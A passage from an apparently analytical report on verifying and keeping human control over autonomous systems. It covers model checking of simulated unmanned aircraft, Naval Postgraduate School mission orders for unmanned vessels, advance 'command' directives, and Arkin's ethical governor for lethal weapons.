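| Ignores the labels and tosses a fair coin for each object | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The coin-tosser has the highest share despite having the worst judgement, because the share measures an operator's influence and not the quality of their decisions. For the same reason, an operator who investigates every object and finds the software right each time also scores zero. An assessor would need to know how often the operator's refusals were correct as well as how often they occurred.

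Douer and Meyer also calculated what a rational operator would do. If the software is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and weighs hits and mistakes the same way the person does, the person's share falls below 20%. If the software is three times as good, the person's share is close to zero. Such an operator defers to the software because doing so produces better results, not out of bias. The share is the same whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only veto it, as long as time doesn't matter. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and may expose people to blame for outcomes they barely influenced.

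Their calculation assumes that the person and the software observe different, unrelated features of an object, as an optical camera and a radar might. A reviewer who reads the same database entry as the software has no independent information to add. At Minab, a reviewer with a recent photograph of the site could have contributed something that a second approver reading the same old entry could not.

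The share is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot show whether a particular approval was careful. A model checker cannot calculate the share from a model that only lets the operator approve or refuse, because such a model doesn't include how often real operators refuse. Exercises can supply that information if trainers plant false tracks and record how many the operators reject. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board asked for similar training, on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", as Hawley quotes it.

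## Model checking an unmanned aircraft: the Liverpool experiments

Aviation regulators judge how pilots make decisions by training and examining them. The manufacturer of a conventional aircraft has to show that the machine is safe, but not that the crew will obey the rules. When software takes over some of the crew's decisions, the manufacturer needs evidence about those decisions too. From 2011, a group at the University of Liverpool tried to produce such evidence with model checking. Its aircraft were unarmed and existed only in software, so the results don't directly concern weapons, but they show how engineers can turn rules written for people into properties that a model checker can test, and how much of a rule can be lost in the process.

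### Three rules of the air

The British Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words. Webster, Fisher and colleagues picked three of them for their first study, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011):

- Two aircraft that approach each other head-on must both turn right.
- Near an airfield, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless it has other instructions.
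- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The first two rules can conflict, which made them a harder test. For example, an aircraft near an airfield may be about to turn left when another approaches head-on. The group left out rules about heights and distances because its model contained no such quantities.

The Liverpool researchers wrote the model in PROMELA, a language for describing processes that send each other messages, and checked it with SPIN, a model checker for that language. One process, the Executive, makes the decisions. A sensor unit warns it of approaching aircraft, a navigation manager signals when to change heading, and air traffic control grants or refuses permission to taxi. The model does not represent the airspace, engine or wings, so warnings and navigation messages arrive at arbitrary moments, and SPIN explores every sequence the model allows.

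In temporal logic, □ stands for "always" and ⇒ for "if … then". The rules on head-on approaches and on taxiing become:

□(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right)

□(state = TaxiingToRunwayHoldPosition ⇒ haveATCTaxiClearance)

The second line means that whenever the aircraft is taxiing to the runway, it has clearance from air traffic control. The model satisfied all three rules. Each check took milliseconds. Webster and colleagues did not report state counts.

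Only the taxiing rule always depends on a human decision. The controller in the model grants or refuses permission arbitrarily, so the proof covers both answers. The proof guarantees that the aircraft waits for permission, whether or not the controller has looked at the runway.

### When the sensor misses an aircraft

Real sensors make mistakes, so the group rebuilt the model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In one version, the sensor recognised an approaching aircraft 95% of the time. For that version, PRISM calculated a probability of 0.867 that the Executive would be in its avoidance state whenever another aircraft approached.

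This is lower than 95%, presumably because "always" covers the whole run, so a single miss breaks the property. If misses are independent, the chance of a flight without a miss is 0.95², or roughly 90%, with two encounters and about 86% with three.

Regulators can require that a single failure with catastrophic effects occur no more than once in a billion flying hours. PRISM can help engineers work out how a sensor's error rate affects the whole aircraft, but somebody has to measure that rate first, and the 95% was only an assumption. The model also left out false alarms, which Webster and colleagues considered less of a problem for this rule. False alarms would matter much more on an armed system such as the Patriot, whose crew shot down the Tornado in response to one.

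### Beliefs, goals and plans

The first Executive only reacted to messages. The group then rewrote it as a rational agent, a program that chooses its actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a database entry that the program treats as true, and a goal is a result it is working towards. A plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. For example, if a warning of an approaching aircraft arrives during normal flight, one plan turns the unmanned aircraft to the right.

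The agent had 36 plans in the first report and 44 in the conference paper that followed, *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), also by Webster, Fisher and colleagues. The model checker in the later paper, AJPF, runs the agent program itself. This is much slower, and checking a rule now took minutes or hours.

The properties also changed, because they now refer to beliefs. With B for "the agent believes", the rule on taxiing is:

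□(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

The first report prints this formula with a stray "not" in front of the second belief, which would allow the aircraft to taxi only when it does not believe it has clearance. This was probably a misprint, since the conference paper has the correct version. If someone had entered the wrong formula, the checker would have rejected a correct agent, and the counterexample would have exposed the mistake. A property that is too weak is more dangerous, because the program passes and nobody has a reason to recheck the formula.

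To test the method, the group planted a fault by removing the priority that collision avoidance normally has over navigation. The aircraft began to turn right to avoid another aircraft, then turned left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the head-on rule.

The group also made an exception to that rule. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, a sensible pilot will expect it to turn left, and turning right would then make a collision more likely. The group added plans for turning left in this situation. The agent could no longer satisfy the original property, but it satisfied the three properties the group replaced it with, one each for an aircraft that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left and one whose intention is unknown.

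Webster and colleagues see no real conflict with the Rules of the Air, because pilots sometimes have to break a rule to stay safe. That is reasonable, but the engineers changed the property to fit the program, and model checking cannot show whether an exception is justified or merely convenient. Whoever has authority over the rule should have to approve such a change.

### Twenty-three properties

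Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the work in their 2014 paper, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. Their new Executive guides a virtual aircraft through eleven phases of a mission, from waiting at the departure airport to taxiing in at the destination. It consults seven subsystems, including the fuel system, the route planner and a sensor that detects other aircraft. Consulting them one at a time keeps down the number of states.

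They formulated twenty-three properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air, and most of the others came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice that competent pilots follow even where no rule requires it. Three rules on avoiding collisions share one formula, so there are slightly fewer distinct formulas than properties. The table gives three examples in shortened form, where ◇ means "eventually", A means "the agent does", and □◇ means that something keeps recurring.

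| Requirement | Property | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid other aircraft | □(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)) | The sensor detects the intruder, and the planner finds a safe route round it |
| Check the fuel before taxiing | □(A send(planner, enactRoute, taxi) ⇒ B fuel(taxi, level)) | The fuel system reports the current level |
| Pay attention to air traffic control | □◇B polled(atc) | The radio subsystem passes on every new instruction |

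"Eventually" sets no deadline, so an aircraft that began to avoid an intruder an hour after detecting it would satisfy the first property. Webster and colleagues mention other model checkers that can handle time limits such as "within five seconds", but they did not use one here.

The Liverpool researchers also assumed that a remote pilot could take control at any moment, but did not include the pilot in the model. The proofs therefore don't cover the pilot's override, the function that matters most for human control.

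### A fault that simulated flights missed

One of the properties requires the agent to delete every belief about its fuel level eventually:

□(B fuel(level, L, N) ⇒ ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))

Here L is the amount of fuel, N is the number of the message that reported it, and ¬ means "not". If an old reading stayed in the database next to a new one, the agent might approve a route for which it didn't have enough fuel.

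AJPF found 28 states and refuted the property after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. At the end of the counterexample, the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh airport and was back at the ramp, but the database still held a fuel reading of 200 litres. The engineers searched the program and found that it received three fuel updates per mission but deleted only two. After they added the missing deletion and reran the check, AJPF found 365 states and no violation in 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds.

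That is about twenty seconds per state. There are few states because each covers a long stretch of the program's execution. The successful check ran about 1.7 billion Java instructions in total.

Simulated flights had not revealed the fault because it would have caused trouble only when the aircraft was short of fuel, and the engineers had always given the virtual aircraft enough. This is the study's best evidence for the value of exhaustive search. Even so, AJPF found the fault only because someone had thought to require that old readings be deleted.

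### Five hundred feet

Another rule forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. The group's first property for this rule required the agent to eventually start avoiding if the sensor warned that the aircraft was getting too close. This doesn't guarantee any particular distance. Proving one required a model with positions and speeds, so the group built one in which the unmanned aircraft and another aircraft fly towards each other at the same height, and the other aircraft never gives way. AJPF checked sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the aircraft never came within 500 feet of each other.

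The group then compared this model with a detailed flight simulator, using a sensor range of 20,000 feet. The aircraft came within 1,129 feet of each other in the model and within 820 feet in the simulator, partly because they turned instantly in the model but gradually in the simulator. When the group gave the model the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the closest distance in the model fell to 929 feet. They repeated the check and the property still held.

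The first proof was correct for its model, but the model overstated the separation by 309 feet. The margin was large enough to cover the error, but if it had been only 200 feet in the model, the simulated aircraft could have broken the rule despite the proof. The corrected model still overstated the separation by 109 feet compared with the simulator, which is itself only a model.

A more detailed model can also cover fewer situations. When the sensor reports only "intruder" or "no intruder", the checker can try both reports at every point, whatever caused them. Once the model includes positions, the checker covers only the encounters built into it. The detailed model here had no second intruder and no intruder approaching from the side. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

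### Checking choices instead of outcomes

Most of these properties concern what the agent believes, not where the other aircraft really is. *Verifying autonomous systems* explains why the group chose this approach. Fisher, Dennis and Webster verify that an agent makes the right choice given what it believes, and leave it to other methods to establish whether the belief is true. They express the principle in a formula, in which I stands for "the agent intends" and φ for any goal:

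B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ □¬Iφ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it never intends φ.

This makes the task manageable because the checker can try every combination of messages to the agent without anyone having to predict how the world will behave. The approach also separates accidents from deliberate choices. If a verified aircraft flies into danger, investigators can look for the cause in its information, hardware or surroundings, because the agent would not have chosen a course it believed to be dangerous. Engineers can check that an agent will try to stay safe, whereas safety arguments for crewed aircraft usually just assume this of the pilot, as Fisher and colleagues point out.

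One of their examples is a robot that searches a disaster area. They verified that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. It may still miss someone under the rubble, but they don't count that as an error in its decision. If engineers assume that the sensors detect every survivor, they can prove the stronger result that the robot either finds the person or leaves an area that is really empty. Sensor tests then have to support that assumption.

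Such a proof covers part of the philosophers' tracking condition for human control. It shows that the system responds to a reason once that reason is in its database, but not that the reason gets there. By this standard, the decision to fire on the Tornado was correct, because the crew followed the firing rules. The law of armed conflict requires more, because its rule on precautions also covers how attackers verify their beliefs.

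An agent can also pass verification by never consulting its sensor, because it then never believes that an intruder is near and never has to avoid one. The 2014 properties about consulting subsystems partly prevent this by requiring the agent to keep asking for information, but they can't ensure that the information is accurate.

### When every plan breaks a rule

In the dropped-wing case, the programmers foresaw a situation in which the aircraft should break a rule and wrote an exception for it, but they cannot foresee every such situation. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster (2016) addressed this problem in *Formal Verification of Ethical Choices in Autonomous Systems*. When every available plan breaks some rule, their agent uses an ethical policy to choose the least bad plan. They verified that it makes this choice correctly based on its beliefs.

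In a hypothetical example, an aircraft's engine has failed and it must land at once. Its designers have ranked three rules from most to least serious: do not endanger people, do not damage property, and do not land without permission. The agent compares landing sites by the most serious rule that landing there would break.

| Landing site | Rules broken | Most serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| Field with people walking in it | Endangering people, landing without permission | Endangering people |
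| Car park full of empty cars | Damaging property, landing without permission | Damaging property |
| Disused runway | Landing without permission | Landing without permission |

The agent should choose the runway if the aircraft can reach it, otherwise the car park, and the field only if it can reach neither. The property to check is that the agent never chooses a site while it believes that another site within reach involves a less serious breach. With three sites there are seven combinations in which at least one is within reach, and a model checker can try them all. If someone is asleep in one of the cars and the camera misses them, the agent may still choose the car park, and the proof remains valid because the property only covers what the agent believes.

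The proof also assumes a ranking that people have to choose, and they may disagree about whether property matters more than permission. Comparing only the most serious breach also ignores probability, so a tiny risk of hitting a walker counts the same as a near certainty. Fisher and colleagues had already listed probabilities and degrees of seriousness as future work in 2013.

A ranking lets people set priorities in advance, but the agent then applies it to situations that nobody considered. Van Diggelen and colleagues found that the line between carrying out a moral decision and making one is unclear, and this agent is close to that line. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) cite the 2016 study as an example of existing work on ethical behaviour. They want a more unified way to specify ethical, legal and social expectations,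 and warn that some of the resulting properties may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could settle them in every case.

### From research models to vehicles in service

Researchers who apply formal methods to autonomous robots use model checking more than any other technique. In *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) selected 181 relevant papers from 2007 to 2024 out of 20,764 search results. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification, which checks a system while it operates, and 18 used theorem proving. The search terms named these three methods, which may have inflated their share. Only 31 papers dealt with components such as neural networks, from which engineers can't read the reasons for a decision as they can from an agent's beliefs and plans. Such papers have become more common since 2018, but only six appeared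 in 2024.

Leahy and colleagues consider verifying decisions that depend on opaque AI an unsolved problem. They also write that it is unclear how to verify a system's internal picture of its surroundings, a task the Liverpool method leaves to others. A runtime monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but it can't decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier or stop altogether.

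Azaiez and colleagues did not count how many of the verified models belong to vehicles in service, but the number is probably small. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe eleven case studies from a 2024 workshop in which Fisher and Dennis took part. They include a drone for inspecting mines, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and a robot arm for catching space debris. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, laboratories and test platforms, and Farrell and colleagues don't describe any of the systems as in routine service. Engineers tested the robot arm on hardware and found limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

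One of the eleven is a French Army challenge in which operators in a vehicle work with robots and try to advance without being detected. It is still an open question how to guarantee that a robot stops and warns the operator when it can't find a way forward, or turns back when it loses contact. Human control depends on such functions, and they are much easier to specify than the choice of a lawful target.

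In 2014 Webster and colleagues noted that AJPF itself would also have to pass a rigorous assessment before aviation authorities could accept its results. Farrell and colleagues expect shared benchmark cases and standard templates for evidence within ten years, and reusable patterns for assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system meets a stated claim, in the decade after that. They expect broad acceptance by regulators to take more than twenty years.

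## Limits written into orders: the Naval Postgraduate School's unmanned vessels

The robots in the French Army challenge should turn back when they lose contact with their operators. An underwater vehicle can't work that way, because seawater blocks most radio waves and the vehicle loses radio contact soon after it dives. Underwater sound carries little data, and surfacing to communicate may reveal the vehicle's position. The vehicle may be out of contact for days, and during that time nobody can approve or veto what it does. If people control it at all, they do so through decisions they made before launch.

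Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Robert McGhee and Curtis Blais have tried to make such decisions precise enough for a machine to follow. Their Ethical Control project at the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in Monterey, California, grew out of work on underwater vehicles in the 1990s. According to the school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, well-structured orders can give commanders confidence that distant vehicles will follow instructions and "will not do what they are forbidden to do". The researchers want a vehicle to carry out orders that an officer has understood and tested, and they don't try to give it moral judgement.

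In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (2013), Brutzman, Davis and colleagues chose a fairly easy setting. They point out that few civilians move about underwater, that charts show most structures on the seabed, and that trawlers and divers are easy to locate.

### A captain made of logic

The control software, the Rational Behavior Model, copies the chain of command on a crewed submarine. The bottom layer moves the rudder and diving planes, as sailors would. The middle layer fills the role of the watch officers by following routes, avoiding obstacles, searching areas and keeping track of the surroundings. The top layer, in the captain's role, starts a goal such as "search Area A", waits for the middle layer to report how the goal ended, and picks the next goal from that report alone.

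In the group's first vehicle, Phoenix, the top layer worked out its actions by logical inference from rules and facts. Phoenix performed well at sea in the mid-1990s, but its builders realised that, in general, nobody can prove this kind of reasoning correct for a given mission. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) tell this history in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a report funded by the arms manufacturer Raytheon. For the next vehicle, Aries, the group wrote each mission as a finite set of goals and fixed what would follow each possible outcome of a goal. They could then check every possible sequence of outcomes before launch.

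The researchers call this arrangement a mission execution automaton. It consists of the table of goals and an outside agent that carries them out and returns one of a small, fixed set of responses. The agent can be a vehicle, a simulator or a person at a keyboard, and the top layer works the same way with all three.

Originally, a goal could only succeed or fail. The group later added a third outcome, an exception, for when the vehicle is about to break a constraint. The table shows their standard example, an unarmed survey mission. The exception column uses a simple rule, break off and go home, which is this report's own illustration.

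| Goal | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Area A | Take a sample | Search Area B | Return |
| Take a sample in Area A | Search Area B | Return | Return |
| Search Area B | Meet second vehicle | Meet second vehicle | Return |
| Meet second vehicle in Area C | Return | Return | Return |
| Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted | Mission aborted |

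Counting backwards from the return gives the number of different runs. The return can end in three ways. Each of the meeting's three outcomes leads to the return, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 runs from the meeting. There are 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 from the search of Area B, 21 + 3 + 3 = 27 from the sample, and 27 + 21 + 3 = 51 from the start. Without the exception column, there would be 18 runs from the start.

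An officer can test these runs by playing the part of the vehicle. The program outputs a goal, and the officer types in how it ended before the program outputs the next one. The same answers always produce the same mission, so 51 sessions cover everything the top layer can do. Brutzman and colleagues designed the orders so that mission specialists who are not programmers can read and test them, and then reasonably accept legal accountability for any errors. This helps with the philosophers' tracing condition, because the person who will answer for the mission learns how it branches.

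The method has limits even for unarmed missions. A chain of eight goals with three outcomes each can have up to 3⁸, or 6,561, runs, too many for an officer to type in. The goals also leave out a lot of detail. A search involves loops and depends on the terrain, so nobody can test it on every possible seabed. The researchers handle this by counting a search that exceeds a time limit as a failure, which the orders already have a branch for.

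### Constraints with a yes or no answer

A constraint can apply to one goal or to the whole mission. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) gives no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions as examples. In the survey mission, the vehicle has to stay 1,000 metres away from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. It must also be able to detect vessels on the surface within 5,000 metres. The Liverpool group's proofs took an aircraft's beliefs as given, whereas this last rule requires the vehicle to break off if it detects that its sensors no longer have enough range. The rule doesn't help if a sensor fails without any sign of a fault.

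Every constraint must be a question with a definite yes or no answer, such as "Is the vehicle outside the hazardous area?" A question like "Would the expected civilian harm be excessive?" doesn't qualify. The only way to handle such a question in the orders is to leave it to a person and make that person's permission a constraint. In the 2013 paper, Brutzman and colleagues imagine an enemy submarine that escapes into a protected marine reserve. The pursuing vehicle must either abort the mission and return to base or ask its commanders what to do.

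An exception can also mean that going on would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle can't tell whether it has succeeded. If the orders have only one exception branch for each goal, the vehicle responds to all three the same way, although an officer might want it to wait in one case and leave at once in another.

### Searching the orders for gaps

Testing every branch of the orders shows what they do, but an officer may still overlook a constraint that nobody wrote down. The group therefore built an ontology, a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, with rules about how they relate. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and a constraint on the mission applies to all its goals. A vehicle may perform a mission only if it can carry out every goal and recognise an impending breach of every constraint. If a planner orders a vehicle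 to keep away from surface vessels but chooses one without a sensor that can find them, the planner should get an error before launch.

Finding an omission is harder than finding a contradiction. Ontology software normally treats anything unstated as unknown rather than false, so it does not flag an attack goal when the planner forgot to require permission, since the permission might exist elsewhere. The group therefore also uses SPARQL, a query language that can search for what is missing from a set of records. A planner could ask for every attack goal that has no constraint requiring human permission, and if the orders were correct, the list would be empty. Brutzman and colleagues want such queries to establish whether the orders satisfy all prerequisites and the rules of engagement, but a query can find only the kinds of omission that someone thought to check for.

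### Is this model checking?

These checks partly overlap with model checking. Going through all 51 runs of the survey mission exhaustively searches a finite model, so it gives the same certainty about the order of goals as model checking would. But no one states a property in temporal logic, and the officer has to notice anything wrong. The group also mentions automatic tests for loops and unreachable goals, which are close to what a model checker does. The ontology is less similar, because it examines how the orders are written and not what happens as the mission unfolds.

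A model checker would do the job with less effort, because it would examine the table's seven states (five goals and two endings) instead of running 51 missions. Its advantage becomes decisive when a mission contains loops, which it handles routinely, as in the door example. The group's method of testing every run requires orders without loops, because a loop without a limit allows infinitely many runs. But Brutzman and colleagues found that their anti-piracy mission needed loops, since a vessel may have to return to an earlier decision before it uses force. Their remedy is to limit the number of repeats or the time. In 2020 they still listed expressing these limits precisely in the orders as future work.

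Somebody could check the anti-piracy orders against a property such as

□(goal = Attack ⇒ permissionReceived)

which requires that whenever the vessel is attacking, it has received permission. The property doesn't say when the permission was given. That matters because the project allows a supervisor to authorise lethal force either in real time or in advance, with the authorisation stored in the vehicle's memory. A proof would hold in both cases unless the engineer used separate variables for live and stored permission, or made stored permission expire.

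### The hospital ship that sounds like a warship

The group wrote four standard missions of increasing difficulty. In the first, a vehicle helps recover a sailor who has fallen overboard close to the ship. In the second, it follows a drifting lifeboat beyond the horizon. In the third, an armed vessel defends a merchant ship against pirates and must have a human order before it uses lethal force. In the fourth, armed unmanned vessels patrol around a naval task force, and an enemy makes a hospital ship emit the electronic signals of a warship.

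The researchers wrote this last mission in two versions. In the version without ethical control, the vessels detect the signals, match them to a threat and attack. The result is a war crime against a friendly or neutral ship, which is what the enemy wanted. The other version adds steps between detection and attack:

1. The vessels detect the threatening signals.
2. They compare the signals with other information and classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown.
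3. A human supervisor must confirm the classification and permit lethal force.
4. Without that permission the vessels do not attack. They report the threat and search for whoever is behind it.

Both versions start from the same signals, so the different outcomes come from the orders alone. But the designers knew about the deception when they wrote the steps, so the good outcome doesn't show that the orders would defeat one nobody had thought of. Like the Patriot crew's approval in the Tornado case, the supervisor's confirmation adds little unless it is based on something other than the false signal, such as the hospital ship's reported position.

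The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* argues that telling friend from foe is much simpler at sea than on land. The decoy mission shows how an enemy could remove that advantage. In the same mission, if contact is lost, a rule that requires live permission protects the hospital ship but leaves the task force open to a real warship. Stored permission would let the vessels respond to the warship, but it would also let them attack the hospital ship if the decoy led them to misclassify it.

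### What has run at sea

There is much less evidence for the constraints than for the rest of the design. The table shows the status Brutzman and colleagues reported in August 2020.

| Part of the project | Status |
|---|---|
| Missions with success and failure branches | Ran at sea on Aries |
| Constraints as a third outcome | Simulated; neither Phoenix nor Aries had ethical constraints |
| Sailor overboard, in eight phases | Simulated, with a person supplying the outcomes |
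| The other three standard missions | Specified as flow diagrams and laid out in the group's simulator |
| Automatic testing of every branch in every mission | Future work |
| Sea trials of the standard missions, and a test that vehicles must pass before service | Recommended |

The report claims simulated evidence of correctness for all four missions but says that all of them still need demonstrations of the full method. The simulations can show that the top layer follows its table, but they provide little evidence about whether a real vessel would detect in time that it was about to break a constraint.

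### From control to command

The Naval Postgraduate School researchers argue that people can supervise a vehicle ethically without constant communication. Devitt (2023) makes a philosophical case for this kind of claim in *Meaningful Human Command*. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander could sign an "advance control directive" before a mission, while there is still time to think. It would describe the vehicle and the conditions it can cope with, the missions it may carry out and their limits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, and who is responsible for what. It would also list the records the vehicle must keep for later review.

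The directive depends on how well commanders prepare, so Devitt wants them to rehearse with the system in simulations that run at a speed people can follow. A simulator would slow down a cyber defence that reacts faster than anyone can think, and speed up an undersea patrol on which almost nothing happens. She also takes a test of validity from medicine, where a directive has more legal weight if the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with experts. Commanders given only partial information to suit someone else's agenda would not be morally responsible for what they signed. Better preparation would help the overconfident commander who caused the responsibility gap in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, provided the simulations reveal the weapon's weaknesses.

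The comparison with medicine has two weak points. Patients decide about their own bodies, whereas a commander's directive authorises harm to people who never agreed to it. Doctors and relatives can also interpret a care directive at the bedside and see when the patient's situation differs from the one it describes, but a submerged vehicle has nobody with it to do this. Devitt argues that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should set out the justification and open it to scrutiny. She does not claim that a directive makes a weapon acceptable.

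Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the phrase "meaningful human control". They build on mission command, a military philosophy in which commanders state the purpose of an operation and the result they want, and leave subordinates to decide how to achieve it. An autonomous system would be treated as a subordinate, acting on its own initiative within the commander's intent. They argue that control in the usual sense needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

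This argument works against a strict version of human control. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator has direct oversight and can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require neither, and Horowitz and Scharre counted fire-and-forget missiles as under effective control. Much of what the new phrase permits was therefore already possible under "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues also hold that responsibility is never absent, because a weapon's deployment always follows from a chain of human decisions. That chain identifies who took part, but it doesn't establish that any of them understood the weapon well enough to answer for it.

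They are cautious about treating machines as subordinates, and adopt Bunker's earlier ratings of how far machines can meet the principles of mission command. Competence and accepting risk get a "yes". Shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative get "yes and no", because they depend on the context. Mutual trust gets a "no", because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't return it. Trust allows human commanders to give broad orders, so the analogy between machines and human subordinates fails on the principle it most depends on.

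The two versions of "command" also differ in what an engineer could prove. A directive that lists permitted actions and limits is close to a set of properties for a model checker. By contrast, somebody would first have to translate a commander's intent, such as "keep the strait open", into such a list, which would leave the machine less freedom to interpret the intent.

### The situation nobody foresaw

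All these proposals face the objection that a commander writes the order in one situation and the vehicle carries it out in another. Devitt herself supplies much of the evidence for this objection. She quotes the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. In medicine, after more than forty years, a wealth of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly.

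Devitt replies that autonomous systems, unlike patients, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change their minds. The restriction helps, because a vehicle that can do less can surprise its commander in fewer ways. But a machine that will not change its mind is still open to the objection, because it will carry out orders that no longer fit the situation. Goose Green supports giving broad intent over detailed plans, but a subordinate needs judgement to act on broad intent, and machines have only some.

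The exception branch in the Naval Postgraduate School's orders is a better answer. The commander only has to specify the conditions under which the mission may continue, not imagine every situation. If one of those conditions is broken, the vehicle breaks off the mission, whatever the reason. Short time limits also help, because they restrict how old the commander's information can become. But the vehicle responds to a surprise only when one of the listed conditions is broken. If a hospital ship moves into an area that the commander believed to be empty, and no condition covers such ships, the vehicle carries on.

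Breaking off also has to be safe. A survey vehicle can usually break off safely, and in most attacks missing an opportunity is better than hitting the wrong target. But if a vehicle abandons a drifting lifeboat because its time limit has expired, people may die. Devitt asks what an autonomous vessel on a secret mission should do if it passes a stranded boat full of civilians. Helping them could reveal its position, and its orders may not mention them. A commander who leaves that case out of the directive has in effect decided that the vessel will sail past.

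## The law of war as machine-checkable permissions: the ethical governor and later designs

With US Army funding, the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues designed an "ethical governor" and by 2009 had a prototype running in simulation. It blocks every lethal action unless some rule requires the action and no rule forbids it. A vessel that follows the Naval Postgraduate School's orders has the opposite default, carrying on unless it is about to break one of its listed constraints.

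The ethical governor is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe speeds. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It provides a second check on every proposal to use lethal force, but doesn't look for targets itself.

### Forbidden, permitted and required

Deontic logic is the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Its standard form adds one operator, O, for "it is obligatory that", and uses it to define permission and prohibition. An act *a* is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory (O¬*a*), and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O¬*a*). The standard form also assumes that obligations never conflict, so anything obligatory is also permitted.

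Military rules sometimes conflict. A commander may order an attack on a convoy that the laws of war forbid because of what is next to it. Arkin's governor therefore checks the prohibitions first, and a single prohibition overrides any number of obligations. Soldiers are often permitted but not required to fire, and in that situation the governor always holds fire.

The prototype stores each rule as a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a description, an on/off switch, and a logical condition. The laws of war are in long-term memory, and two people must authorise any change to them. The rules of engagement for the current mission are in short-term memory. The conditions are written in ordinary propositional logic, so only the label "prohibition" or "obligation" is deontic. Arkin told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep" because so much is already explicit.

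Keeping the logic shallow also avoids some well-known puzzles. Suppose soldiers must not wound civilians, and must give first aid to any they do wound. A programmer might write the second rule as O(wound ⇒ aid). In standard deontic logic, the first rule also implies O(wound ⇒ ¬aid), because someone who never wounds a civilian satisfies both. The first-aid rule is then useless, because its opposite also holds. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, complain that deontic approaches often run into philosophical problems and are hard to scale up or deploy.

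### A convoy beside a hospital

In one of Arkin's scenarios, a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs patrols an area with marked "kill zones". The researchers set its controller to attack every enemy it recognised, so that the governor would have something to stop. In one zone the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor then works through these steps:

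1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is within a kill zone".
2. It checks the prohibitions, which include attacks on hospitals and attacks outside the mission boundaries. None of them applies to the convoy itself.
3. It looks for an obligation and finds one: "Enemy convoys must be engaged."
4. It takes the most effective weapon, a bomb, and tries different release positions. It discards any that would damage the hospital and estimates the casualties and structural damage for the others.
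5. It compares the result with a table that sets the acceptable harm for five levels of military necessity. This mission is at level 2, which allows low collateral damage but not medium or high.

The governor finds a position from which the bomb damages neither building, and permits the attack, although people in the taxi may die.

In the researchers' made-up weapon data, a bomb has a 90% chance of neutralising a small convoy and can harm non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire has a 20% chance but can harm them only within 20 feet. If the shots are independent, four Hellfires have a chance of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. As written, the algorithm stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result, so it never checks whether a 59% chance would be good enough if it spared the taxi. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons, and a careful commander would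 at least have considered the missiles.

In another scenario, enemy soldiers gather for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack. The rule's description cites the law against attacking cultural property, but its logical condition forbids attacking any target near a cultural landmark. Whoever translated the description into logic made the rule stricter than the law it cites, which was a legal decision, though perhaps a sensible one.

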